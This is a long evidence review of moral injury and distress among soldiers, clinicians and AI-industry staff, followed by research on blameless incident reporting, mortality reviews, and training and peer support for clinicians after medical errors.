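Soldiers very often face events that can cause moral injury. Among soldiers and Marines surveyed in 2003, 20% said they were responsible for the death of a non-combatant, and 60% had seen sick or wounded women and children whom they could not help. In a 2007 survey, 27% of soldiers had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do. Most of them will not have developed a lasting injury, so these figures measure exposure much better than illness. *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*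 (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) claims that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury, but this figure is also a much better measure of exposure than of illness.

### Doctors who cannot give good care

Wendy Dean, a psychiatrist, and Simon Talbot, a plastic surgeon, brought the idea of moral injury into medicine. In *Physicians aren’t ‘burning out.’ They’re suffering from moral injury* (Talbot and Dean, 2018), they argue that "being unable to provide high-quality care and healing" hurts doctors. A doctor knows what a patient needs but must also meet the demands of the insurer, the hospital's finances and the electronic record, and the patient's needs often come last. The National Academy of Medicine, in a summary of the article under the same title, calls these demands "multiple competing allegiances".

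They object to the word burnout because it suggests that the doctor has run out of strength and needs rest or resilience training. If the cause is a hospital that keeps doctors from doing their job properly, those remedies will not fix it, and the hospital's leaders have to reduce the conflicting demands. The article spread widely, according to epocrates' *Moral injury and its toll on clinicians and patients* (2023), and its writers later wrote a book on the subject.

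Timothy Lesaca, a psychiatrist in Pittsburgh, uses the same argument against the term "second victim". In *The second victim label ignores patient safety reality*, Lesaca (2026) asks readers to imagine a nurse who makes a medication error on a night shift with twice the safe number of patients. She needs support, but Lesaca thinks the urgent question is why anyone allowed that staffing. He says hospitals find it easier to hand out a counselling brochure than to hire more nurses, and that the label suits them because it presents an organisational failure as a matter of one person's feelings. He calls support without organisational repair "emotional triage".

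His article is an opinion piece without data, and hospitals can both support staff and fix wards. Missouri's peer support team did not stop anyone from fixing a ward. Still, a hospital could offer support and leave the ward as it was, because a ward supervisor can send a nurse to a trained colleague the same afternoon at almost no cost but does not control the staffing budget.

Lesaca also agrees with bereaved families that calling a clinician a victim can be offensive. His own term, "injury", may have the same problem, because it also makes the clinician the one who is hurt, but it does at least direct the anger at someone. A family in the Nottingham case might well have accepted that the hospital had wronged the registrar by leaving him to supervise a procedure in his first days, and still wanted to know why he didn't check the route on the label.

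### Whether the term now covers too much

Onnink, Correll and colleagues count at least 12 definitions of moral injury. Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Moral Injury the Defining Problem of Our Time?* lists doctors rationing hospital beds, prison guards enforcing solitary confinement, and survivors who went along with their abusers among the people to whom writers now apply the term. If it covers both a Marine who shot through a baby and a doctor who spends too long on paperwork, a clinician may not learn much about either from it.

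Talbot and Dean's use of "moral injury" departs from the theory of Litz and colleagues, which requires a severe and abrupt violation. Talbot and Dean mostly describe small violations that accumulate daily. Nursing already had a name for this, "moral distress," which the philosopher Andrew Jameton used in the 1980s for nurses who believed they knew the right thing to do but felt powerless to do it, for instance when doctors continued aggressive treatment of a child at the parents' urging.

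There are decent replies. Skeadas and colleagues accept that moral stress lies on a continuum, and that people close to violence may have more severe symptoms. Litz (2019), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury*, notes that nearly all the early discussion concerned combatants, and that few people outside the military had considered how harming others might injure the person who did it. On that view, the concept was too narrow before, and a surgeon whose mistake killed a child is an obvious candidate for moral injury. Shay's version also applies well outside the military, since hospitals and companies have people in authority who make some life-and-death decisions.

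It is probably sensible to keep "moral injury" for lasting harm after a serious violation and to use "moral distress" for the rest. Talbot and Dean would lose a striking headline, but their main point would still hold, because a hospital that prevents good care is at fault whichever term is used.

### Strain among people who work on AI

Evidence about AI staff is recent and thin. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a Korean account of a Financial Times story from 22 September 2026, reports that several staff at the UK AI Security Institute had taken leave or had professional counselling for mental health reasons. The institute is a government body, outside the AI companies, that tests the most capable models. Four people familiar with the matter attributed this partly to intense testing before each new release, and also mentioned how fast the technology was improving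 and spreading. The story describes anxiety and burnout among people who build models as well as people who test them, but gives no count that would allow a comparison with other demanding workplaces.

The entrepreneur and researcher Spencer Greenberg has described the closest thing to a count, a 2026 survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider especially important. In the survey, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 56% reported guilt and 54% reported anxiety, while 45% had thought about cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and more often they still functioned but could not rest.

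The sample is small, the respondents chose to take part, and not all of them worked on AI. The word "guilt" is also ambiguous, since here it may mean guilt about taking a weekend off when the stakes seem enormous rather than about having hurt someone. Some people in the field suspect fairly ordinary causes: long hours, short fellowships, and repeated competition for a small number of secure jobs. Junior academics work under much the same conditions and report similar troubles. Both explanations could be true, and the survey cannot separate them.

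Overwork and illness certainly play some part in why leaders in the industry step back. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider article, reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, stepped down because of prolonged stress and poor health, telling colleagues she could no longer keep up with the pace of a start-up. It also lists two other executives who stepped back, one because of a chronic illness and the other because of Lyme disease. Nothing suggests that guilt drove any of the three.

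Red-teamers test a model by trying to make it misbehave, which can mean spending the day playing a predator or a terrorist and reading the model's replies. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that this role-play can cause its own kind of mental harm and that employers should treat it as a workplace safety issue. They look for protective habits among actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, whose jobs make similar demands. Their proposal is well reasoned, but the paper does not measure how many red-teamers are unwell.

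Content moderators and data labellers have the most concrete claims. Skeadas and colleagues describe lawsuits, beginning in 2023, in which Kenyan workers at the outsourcing firm Sama said that reviewing violent and sexual material for Meta and OpenAI had left them with PTSD, depression and anxiety. Some earned as little as a couple of dollars an hour. Those claims mostly describe injury by exposure, but Skeadas and colleagues think moral injury is also particularly acute among these workers, because keeping the job means going along with decisions they believe are wrong. They call moral injury a recurring condition among trust and safety staff, the employees who set and enforce a platform's rules. These employees may see a harm they could reduce, watch the company decide not to bother, and then perhaps get promoted for good work. This fits Shay's definition closely, but Skeadas and colleagues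 give no figures and call for research.

### Fear of what might happen

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, trained models at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that he told the BBC there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity soon if developers did not slow down. He also said that colleagues who had stayed were frightened too.

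Fear of this kind is different from guilt over a death that has already happened. Litz and colleagues' theory begins with something a person has done, seen or failed to stop, but Coxon was afraid of models that nobody had trained yet. The registrar in Nottingham could at least apologise to Wayne Jowett's parents, while a researcher cannot make amends for a catastrophe that may never come. If the danger is real, reassurance could even be wrong. Lowering the risk, or giving the researcher some real say over it, would probably help most.

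In practice the two feelings can mix. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and someone who believes that may feel guilty now for taking part, however it turns out. Other AI staff may have cause for guilt in the ordinary sense, since families have linked deaths to chatbots their teams designed. Nobody appears to have published a study of those teams, so it is not known whether they resemble Scott's clinicians, or feel much about a user they never met.

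### Whether to stay or leave

Others had left before Coxon. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, February 2026) described an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves" and an OpenAI researcher who left the same week over ethical concerns. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

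New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over several years. Their reasons varied, and one concern was military work. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) reports that most had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them. It says they lost trust in the people in charge, as managers listened earnestly and promised to act, and then nothing happened. Shay's account fits this better than Litz's, because the leavers describe people with legitimate authority failing them on a matter they thought could not be more serious. However, one side's story, told after resigning, cannot establish that the managers betrayed them.

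In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. The case for leaving is partly that skilled researchers speed up a company whatever they think of it, and partly that leaving frees them to speak. Coxon's post drew enormous attention, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) traces to it a surge of public concern that grew when the heads of AI companies themselves called for a slowdown.

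Part of that effect came from people who stayed, whose words carried weight because they still worked there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that earlier leavers had given similar warnings, but this time two senior employees backed up much of what the departing researcher said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior staff were the most worried. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development.

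People who stay can add that safety work needs access to the newest models, and that a company that loses its worried employees will be left with those who aren't worried. The weakness of this argument is that it can justify staying indefinitely. Marks says companies keep building partly because they fear that a less responsible competitor would get there first. Employees can say the same about their replacements every year. Anyone who makes this argument seriously ought to decide in advance what would make them leave.

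Leaving does not settle a person's conscience either. Litz's list includes failing to prevent a wrong, and a researcher who resigns and later watches a disaster may wonder whether they could have prevented it by staying.

The argument for staying also depends on employees being able to object safely. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. The researchers said the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). This is their side of a dispute, and whistleblower law may or may not protect them. But safety staff who believe them have less reason to stay and are more likely to keep future warnings to themselves.

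## Does protection from blame bring more reports and fewer deaths?

The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed warned that colleagues might now keep quiet. Similarly, supporters of blameless review predict that if an organisation promises not to punish honest errors, people will report more of them. For those reports to save lives, the organisation has to change something in response, and the change has to prevent harm. Good evidence that one step happens doesn't show that the next one does, and researchers have rarely followed all three steps in the same place.

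### Why more reports can be good news

Counting reports is the obvious way to test the promise, but the count is misleading. The number of reports a hospital receives depends on two things:

reports = incidents × share reported

Suppose a hospital has 100 drug errors a year and staff report 10% of them, so managers see 10. The hospital then stops punishing staff for honest errors and fixes some of the problems they report. Errors fall to 80, but staff now report 30% of them, so managers see 24. Patients are safer, but anyone who judges the hospital by its reports will think it has become more than twice as dangerous. Conversely, a hospital can seem to improve every year if its staff grow more afraid to report errors, even when errors haven't fallen.

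The share of errors reported also depends on how many are noticed, since even staff with a kind manager can't report an error nobody has seen. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, describes a heart surgery patient whose drip held lidocaine instead of heparin. An evening nurse spotted the wrong bag more than 24 hours after the patient arrived on the unit. By then, at least six professionals had been responsible for the patient's care since the prescription.

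In most hospitals, staff probably report only a small share of errors. *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* found that 77.4% of the staff surveyed had not filed a single incident report in a year, though some may have had nothing to report. But the same article cites an American survey in which about 35% of doctors and nurses said they reported fewer than a fifth of the drug errors they noticed.

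Regulators in England have nevertheless used reporting rates to judge how safe hospitals are. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, checked whether this is justified, using 2011 figures from the national reporting system. The typical hospital trust filed about six reports per 100 admissions. The correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, was −0.01, practically zero. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to assess safety.

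Their result means regulators have no reason to worry about a hospital that reports a lot, but it also shows no sign that such a hospital loses fewer patients. A hospital's overall death rate is a crude measure of lethal errors, though, because most people who die in hospital die of their illness.

### Whether people report more when they feel safe

Edmondson expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors, and she tested this in eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators working separately from her looked for errors by reading charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Meanwhile, she asked 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists to rate their unit and its nurse manager, and 159 did.

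Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units, and the better-rated units had more. The correlation between a unit's rate of detected errors and how well its nurse manager coached staff was 0.74, where 1 would mean the units ranked in the same order on both.

Edmondson concluded that people in the better-led units were more willing to talk about their errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking matched the order of the error rates except for one unit. Harvard Magazine reports that a nurse in one of the punitive units who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Nurse managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

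Separating the errors by how investigators learned of them also supports this reading. Errors known only through voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with good coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few units. Drug reactions that involved no error had no link to leadership, which counts against the idea that the open units simply had sicker patients.

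The study is small, and Edmondson does not claim it shows that open units are safer, though people often retell it that way. She writes that actual errors are "confounded inextricably with detected errors", so the open units may have made fewer errors, more, or about the same number. Her later work named the idea psychological safety, a shared belief in a team that speaking up or admitting a mistake will not bring punishment. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety discussed errors and asked for help more often, and that outside observers rated their work more highly. That study also looked at teams at a single point in time.

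According to Edmondson, psychological safety is a property of small groups, typically four to 20 people, and depends heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. If so, a policy issued by head office may not change a ward whose manager still humiliates people. The English data fit this. Trusts where more staff said the employer punished people involved in incidents had lower reporting rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.18). Encouragement to report had a slightly stronger link (0.26), and whether staff thought the trust treated people fairly had no detectable link (0.07). These figures all come from one year and from whole trusts, so they could easily hide large differences between wards.

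Fear seems to matter more when researchers ask individuals about it. For *Incident Reporting Behaviours and Associated Factors among Nurses*, Engeda (2016) surveyed nurses at one Ethiopian hospital, where a quarter had reported incidents. The odds that a nurse had reported were about a tenth as high among those who feared a legal penalty, and about a quarter as high among those who feared sanctions from managers. These numbers probably overstate the effect of fear, because nurses who have never filed a report may name it as a respectable excuse. Fear of losing colleagues' respect was linked to about as large a drop in reporting as fear of managers, and no employer can promise that colleagues will still respect a nurse who reports.

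Aviation reporting changed far more when reports began going to NASA instead of the FAA. Pilots' immunity stayed much the same, so they were probably responding to the change in who received their reports.

Reports can rise without any new protection. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* describes a course for residents (junior doctors). Their reports rose from 19 to 44 over eight months, while reporting in a comparison group of residents did not change. The increase lasted at least another eight months, but the average was still about one report for every three residents. Mersey Care's rise in reports after 2016 could also have had several causes.

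Some staff don't report errors for practical reasons rather than fear. In Kuwait, 31% said that getting no feedback put them off reporting, and 30% blamed long and complicated forms. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that punishment was a major deterrent but also mentions workload, poor computer systems and lack of feedback. Fear very likely suppresses reports, and removing it probably helps. The size of the effect is unknown because none of these studies randomly assigned staff to receive protection from blame.

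### Whether reports and reviews change practice

Research on M&Ms relies heavily on asking the people who attend them. *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) found 16 eligible studies published since 2012, 13 of which used surveys, mostly of the meetings' organisers and participants. The review excluded studies of patients' outcomes because it focused on how the meetings work, and it concluded that there is too little evidence to say how best to run them.

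Several of the studies found that the two usual aims, teaching trainees and improving the hospital, conflicted. One study tested anonymous meetings. Participants liked the anonymity, but it made no difference to how much they thought they learned or to whether the discussion concerned the system or individuals. *Perioperative team-based morbidity and mortality conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and Hannenberg, 2023) reviews meetings that bring together everyone involved in an operation and reports generally positive results for safety and teaching.

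The most informative study of what happens after the meeting, *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* (François, Prate and colleagues, 2016), observed 59 conferences at three French university hospitals and followed their decisions for a year. The conferences produced 282 planned improvements, though 17 of the 59 produced none that the researchers could find. Staff fully or partly carried out 76% of the improvements, a much better record than earlier reviews of M&Ms would suggest. But they evaluated only 26% in any way, and only 12% with a formal measurement or audit.

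The kinds of improvement made are more worrying. About a quarter were new or revised checklists, protocols and policies, and another 11% were training. Only 7% provided equipment. These figures fit the usual criticism of root cause analysis, a method in which investigators work backwards from an accident to the conditions that allowed it. Critics say that investigators find a flaw in the system and then recommend a reminder, which depends on tired people remembering it. A spinal needle that doesn't fit the wrong syringe works however tired the doctor is, but it costs more and takes years to introduce, while a ward sister can write a protocol within days.

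The French conferences were not a fair test of root cause analysis, because only three of the 59 used a structured method to find causes and fewer than half looked thoroughly for underlying factors. Nearly all discussed clinical practice, but about half discussed communication or organisation. The weak fixes may therefore be due as much to shallow analysis as to the method.

François and colleagues also found two features that stood out in productive conferences after statistical adjustment: presenting cases in a standard format with slides, and keeping a record of decisions. The study's method partly explains the second result. The researchers found many of the improvements by reading the conferences' records, so departments that wrote down their decisions were bound to score higher.

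The evidence for after-action reviews is stronger, though it addresses only the narrower question of whether they improve performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. The average benefit was 0.79 standard deviations, so a typical person or team that held a review did better than about 79% of the comparison group. Few training methods have as large an effect. Teams gained most when they led the review themselves, and recordings or other objective records helped.

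These studies measured knowledge, task performance, attitudes such as confidence, and processes such as communication (QIC-WD, *After-Action Reviews*, 2021), but not deaths or injuries. Most of the rigorous studies took place in training, with soldiers finding their way across country or junior doctors resuscitating a simulated newborn. They are good evidence that people who review an exercise do the next one better. They do not show how much of the benefit comes from freedom from blame, because the researchers compared reviews by who led them, how structured they were and what records they used.

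### Whether the changes save lives

Two randomised trials, both in maternity care, have tested whether death reviews reduce harm to patients. Cochrane's *Reviewing deaths to prevent mothers and children from dying in the future* (2020) searched for trials and other controlled studies of reviews of deaths among mothers, babies and young children, and found only these two.

The larger effect came from a trial in Senegal and Mali. Dumont, Fournier and colleagues (*Quality of care, risk management, and technology in obstetrics*, 2013) randomly assigned 46 hospitals to a two-year programme or to no outside help. A doctor and a midwife from each of the 23 programme hospitals took a six-day course, including three days on emergency childbirth care and one on reviewing mothers' deaths. They then set up a committee to review deaths, and an outside instructor visited every three months.

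Staff who took no part in the programme counted deaths in the year before and the year after it, using every available register, including the morgue's. A hospital could not lower its count by leaving deaths unreported, so the count is far more trustworthy than incident reports.

| Hospitals | Deaths per 1,000 women, programme (before → after) | Deaths per 1,000 women, no programme (before → after) | Adjusted odds ratio |
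|---|---|---|---|
| In the capital | 2.5 → 1.4 | 2.8 → 3.2 | 0.86 |
| District | 16.1 → 9.5 | 8.8 → 9.9 | 0.65 |
| Regional | 18.1 → 15.5 | 13.3 → 10.2 | 1.02 |
| All | 10.3 → 6.8 | 8.1 → 7.1 | 0.85 |

An odds ratio of 0.85 means the odds of dying fell by 15% more in the programme hospitals than in the others, with a plausible range of 2% to 27%. This is an impressive result for a review programme, but it cannot all be attributed to the reviews, because the same hospitals also received clinical training and regular expert visits. Cochrane warns that reviews alone may achieve less.

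The programme hospitals also started with a higher death rate, which is the main reason they improved more. By the final year the two groups had almost the same rate. Unusually high death rates tend to fall even without intervention, and Dumont and colleagues' adjustments for differences in patients and equipment only partly solve this problem. Regional hospitals showed no benefit, but four of the seven without the programme had begun reviewing deaths anyway, so the trial was hardly comparing reviews with no reviews there.

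The French trial, OPERA, is closer to the question because it tested M&Ms themselves. Maternity units in the programme received a briefing on national guidelines, then held a series of conferences on babies who had died or become ill. Deaths among babies changed little or not at all, but they were already very rare. Across 165,353 births, illness linked to poor care fell (odds ratio 0.62, plausible range 0.40 to 0.95). The odds ratio is unadjusted, and whether poor care contributed to a baby's illness is partly a matter of opinion.

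Both trials tested whether reviewing deaths, together with training, is better than existing practice, but neither compared blameless reviews with reviews that assign blame. Cochrane notes that badly run reviews could make care worse by leaving staff feeling blamed and humiliated, but neither trial reported on such effects.

Weaker studies have found some larger effects and some failures. *Improving Newborn Resuscitation by Making Every Birth a Learning Event* lists places where mortality fell after reviews of baby deaths, by 50% at a hospital in Uganda, by 50% for a time at one in Mozambique, and by 40% in a rural district of South Africa. A programme in India and Kenya that combined such reviews with other improvements did not reduce mortality overall. *Prospective study to explore changes in quality of care and perinatal outcomes*, from Uganda, cites a five-year study of 54 South African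 facilities that started reviews. Deaths fell in 30% of them and rose in 35%, about what one would expect if reviews did nothing and rates varied by chance. Hospitals where deaths happened to fall are more likely to publish a single before-and-after comparison.

Aviation's evidence also consists mostly of before-and-after comparisons, on a much larger scale. The trade magazine ISHN puts the American fatal crash rate at one per 2 million departures in 1996 and one per 120 million when its article was written. A 2021 Wall Street Journal article, quoted on Econlib, attributes the improvement to a group of regulators, executives and union leaders who set up voluntary reporting without punishment after several crashes in the mid-1990s. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) also partly credits voluntary reporting.

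Reporting schemes probably deserve some of the credit. But airliners also gained better terrain and collision warnings in those years, and there is no comparable group of US airlines without reporting schemes. The economy is another confounder. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, found that accidents and incidents at US airlines were strongly associated with fuel prices, stock market swings and other economic conditions.

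### Collecting reports without learning from them

Sceptics think hospitals have become good at gathering reports but make poor use of them. England's system received about 67,000 reports from acute hospitals in its first years, 2003 to 2005, and more than a million in 2013 alone. About 70% of the reports over the decade described incidents that caused no harm. A near miss can be a valuable warning, but someone has to read the report, and a single hazard is hard to find in a national database of millions.

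Learning can also fail before anyone fills in a form. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied how nurses in nine hospitals dealt with errors, such as preparing a patient for a colonoscopy she did not need, and with the much more common everyday problems, such as missing supplies. Nurses usually worked around the problem and went back to their patients, as good nurses are supposed to do, and the next nurse ran into the same problem. A promise of immunity would not have changed this, because the nurses were acting under time pressure rather than out of fear.

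Aviation has the same weakness in places. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that they offered few chances to learn, especially where a pilot's poor decision had caused the incident. Information can also go unused. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, and 67 people died. In data the authorities already had, the National Transportation Safety Board then found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there.

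People in aviation can reply that hospitals copied the form but left out the follow-up that NASA's analysts do. They can add that a reporting scheme exists to find hazards, not to measure safety, so its critics are using the wrong test. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that pilots will report only if they believe someone will respond. The study of European pilots supports part of the reply, since confidential reporting improved learning even there.

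The reply describes a good scheme convincingly, but it is less convincing as proof that reporting made flying safe. Airlines also have an advantage over hospitals. Thousands of crews fly the same approach to the same runway in nearly identical aircraft, so one corrected instruction protects all of them. Wards in Nottingham and Leeds may store their drugs differently, so each has to find its own mistakes.

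### The study that would settle the matter

A decisive trial would give every hospital the same training, reporting form, analysts and review meetings. Half of the hospitals, chosen at random, would also promise in writing not to discipline staff for honest errors they report, while still punishing recklessness. Comparing the two groups would isolate the effect of the protection, which neither of the maternity trials can do.

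Investigators who did not know which hospitals had promised staff protection from blame would read a random sample of patients' records and count the harm. They would compare that count with the staff's reports to find the share of harm reported, a figure missing from almost all the research so far. They would also record what each hospital changed, such as whether it redesigned a needle or issued another reminder. If reports rose but harm did not fall, they could see where the process had broken down.

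The Ugandan researchers favour a stepped-wedge design for testing reviews of baby deaths, and it would suit this question too. All the hospitals start without the promise and adopt it in a random order, and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting. Hospitals are easier to recruit because all of them eventually get the promise.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it would need. If one patient in 100 dies, detecting a 15% fall in the death rate by the usual statistical standards takes about 64,000 patients in each group. If one in 1,000 dies, it takes about 645,000. Both numbers rise once researchers allow for patients in the same hospital having similar risks. Researchers running a trial in a rich country would therefore have to count serious injuries as well as deaths. They would also have to ask staff whether they believed the promise of protection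 from blame.

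## Does support help, and is it better given before the error?

Most research on support for clinicians has examined whether they want it. Simms-Ellis, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding 'second victims' in healthcare*, collected 99 studies published between 2010 and 2022, and only 11 tested whether any kind of help worked. Three tested preparation before an error, and all three reported good results. The other eight tested peer support afterwards, with mixed results. Simms-Ellis and colleagues judge the evidence for preparation to be stronger, but the individual studies hardly justify that conclusion.

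### What clinicians want and what they get

In 72 of the studies, researchers asked staff what help they wanted after an incident, what help they got, or both. The table shows the number of studies in which each kind of help ranked near the top.

| Kind of help | Studies where staff wanted it | Studies where staff got it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer support | 28 | 46 |
| Practical help and guidance | 27 | not in the top five |
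| Professional mental health care | 21 | 11 |
| A meeting to clarify what happened | 18 | 15 |
| A supportive culture that learns from errors | 14 | not in the top five |
| Support from managers | not in the top five | 23 |
| M&M conference | not in the top five | 7 |

These are counts of studies, not people, and "peer support" here can mean a trained volunteer or a colleague who helps with the workload. Still, the gap in practical help is large. Clinicians wanted a quiet place to recover, lighter duties for a while, and someone to explain the investigation and help them talk to the family. A trained peer can explain the investigation but can't give a nurse time off. Clinicians wanted to ask for time off themselves, because a manager who sends them home may seem to have stopped trusting them.

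### Preparing people before an error

Hilfiker complained that medicine had given him no way to face his mistakes. The three preparatory courses are meant to fix this by telling clinicians that they will probably be involved in an error and what they may feel afterwards.

Johnson, Simms-Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Can we prepare healthcare professionals and students for involvement in stressful healthcare*, tested training for 66 midwives, paramedics, doctors and students in northern England. Participants attended a half-day workshop in small groups, each drawn from a single profession, and a trainer later coached them individually by phone. The workshop used methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Participants worked through cases from their own jobs and practised explaining a failure to themselves in less damning ways.

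Participants' confidence in coping with an adverse event, on a scale from 3 to 12, averaged 8.0 before the workshop, 10.5 immediately after and 10.9 four to six weeks later. By then half of the participants had stopped responding, and students were much more likely to drop out than qualified staff. In interviews, several participants thought the workshop worked best for people who had already been through an adverse event, although it was meant to reach people before their first.

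In *The Second Victim Phenomenon After a Clinical Error*, Mira, Carrillo and colleagues (2017) tested an online course with 266 Spanish clinicians, who each spent about five hours on it over about two months. In 15 short films, actors showed good and bad ways of handling situations such as telling a family that surgeons had left something inside the patient. Scores on a 12-question test of basic facts rose from 6.9 to 8.8, and scores on eight questions about what to do after an error rose from 6.3 to 7.2. Some mistaken beliefs remained after the course. For example, 38% of the clinicians still thought a hospital in a crisis should say nothing for the first 24 hours.

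*When Bad Things Happen* (Musunur, Waineo and colleagues, 2020) describes a single one-hour session on medical errors for a class of 300 second-year medical students at Wayne State University in Detroit. The students watched a film in which three of their teachers talked about errors they had made, then discussed those errors in small groups led by local doctors. On a five-point scale, students' awareness of where to find help rose by more than a point, and their confidence in coping with an error rose by half a point. Few senior doctors at the M&Ms that Pierluissi's team observed admitted an error of their own, so there is some value in these students hearing several do so before they started work on the wards.

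None of the three studies had a comparison group, and none followed anyone until they made an error. A course that explains where to get help will nearly always raise the number of people who say they know where to find it. Johnson's team wrote its own three-item confidence scale, and one item covers whether people know what they would do to manage their stress after an adverse event, which the workshop had just taught them. Mira and colleagues state that they did not test whether their course changed anything beyond knowledge. Simms-Ellis led the review and also helped to run Johnson's workshops, which is a reason to check the review's preference for preparation against the studies themselves.

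Later courses have the same weakness. *Enhancing Coping and Communication Strategies Following Medical Errors* (2026) reports that 78 first-year paediatric residents felt more comfortable about coping with an error after a one-hour online workshop. *From Healer to Harmer* (Grant, Warns and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer session for students about to graduate, which also teaches them to help a fellow junior doctor after an error.

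Studies of general resilience training, which have used stronger methods, are less encouraging. In *Does a brief workshop change clinical associate students' resilience?*, Rogers (2016) found no significant change in South African students eight weeks after a short workshop. *Conceptual Considerations for Understanding Resilience in Healthcare Students* cites a Cochrane review of 30 randomised trials. The reviewers had very little certainty that such training affects resilience, anxiety or stress, and found no evidence of an effect on depression or well-being. Johnson and colleagues would answer that general training is the wrong test, because their training addressed one specific danger of the job. They may be right, but they have not yet run the controlled trial they call for.

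### Practising with errors

Error management training invites people to make mistakes. Trainees get only basic instructions, explore the task for themselves and hear that errors are a good way to learn. The usual alternative leads them through the correct steps to minimize errors.

In a 2008 meta-analysis, the psychologists Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 experiments with 2,183 participants. Error management training improved performance by 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical trainee who had it did better than about 67% of those who did not. The advantage appeared only after the training. It was large (0.80) on new tasks that worked differently from the practice ones and small (0.20) on tasks that resembled them. This makes sense, because someone who has only followed correct steps has not practiced working out what to do when those steps no longer fit.

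Most of the experiments taught harmless skills such as using computer software, but the method has also worked in medicine. Lise Dyre and colleagues reported in 2017 that medical students who learned ultrasound this way on a simulator later scanned real patients better than students taught to avoid errors.

This evidence is about skill. Its only link to distress is an earlier experiment, in which Keith and Frese found that the method worked partly because trainees learned to control their frustration and keep thinking about what they were doing. A nurse who has made many errors on a simulator may stay calmer when she makes a real one, and may call for help sooner. Nobody appears to have tested whether she would also be less distressed after a patient's death.

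### Peer support after an error

Researchers usually evaluate peer support by surveying staff before a programme starts and again later. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies published since 2021, including 11 evaluations of support programmes. The gains can look very large. For example, Finney and colleagues surveyed paediatric staff before and after their hospital introduced a programme based on Missouri's. The table also includes two other programmes from the review and one from an anaesthesia department in Galveston, Texas, described in *Peer Support Targeting the Second Victim Phenomenon* (High and Forest, 2025).

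| Programme | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric services (Finney) | Considered support adequate | 35.8% | 89.1% |
| Paediatric services (Finney) | Knew the term "second victim" | 51.8% | 74.0% |
| Galveston anaesthesia | Considered support adequate | 20% | 77% |
| Galveston anaesthesia | Knew the term "second victim" | 32% | 66% |
| Women's services | Received support after an adverse event | 43% | 86% |
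| Outside counselling, 10 people | Median score for trauma symptoms | 30 | 16 |

The Galveston programme shows that a department can set up a support programme quickly, but its figures are weak evidence that support helps. Colleagues nominated the volunteers, and the first nine trained less than two months after the initial survey. Over 12 weeks, volunteers recorded 33 conversations averaging 18 minutes. Most concerned patient care, but some were about other troubles, including bullying. High and Forest aimed for at least five clinicians to take part each week. They met that target in most weeks by counting visits to a web page, because the conversations alone averaged fewer than three a week.

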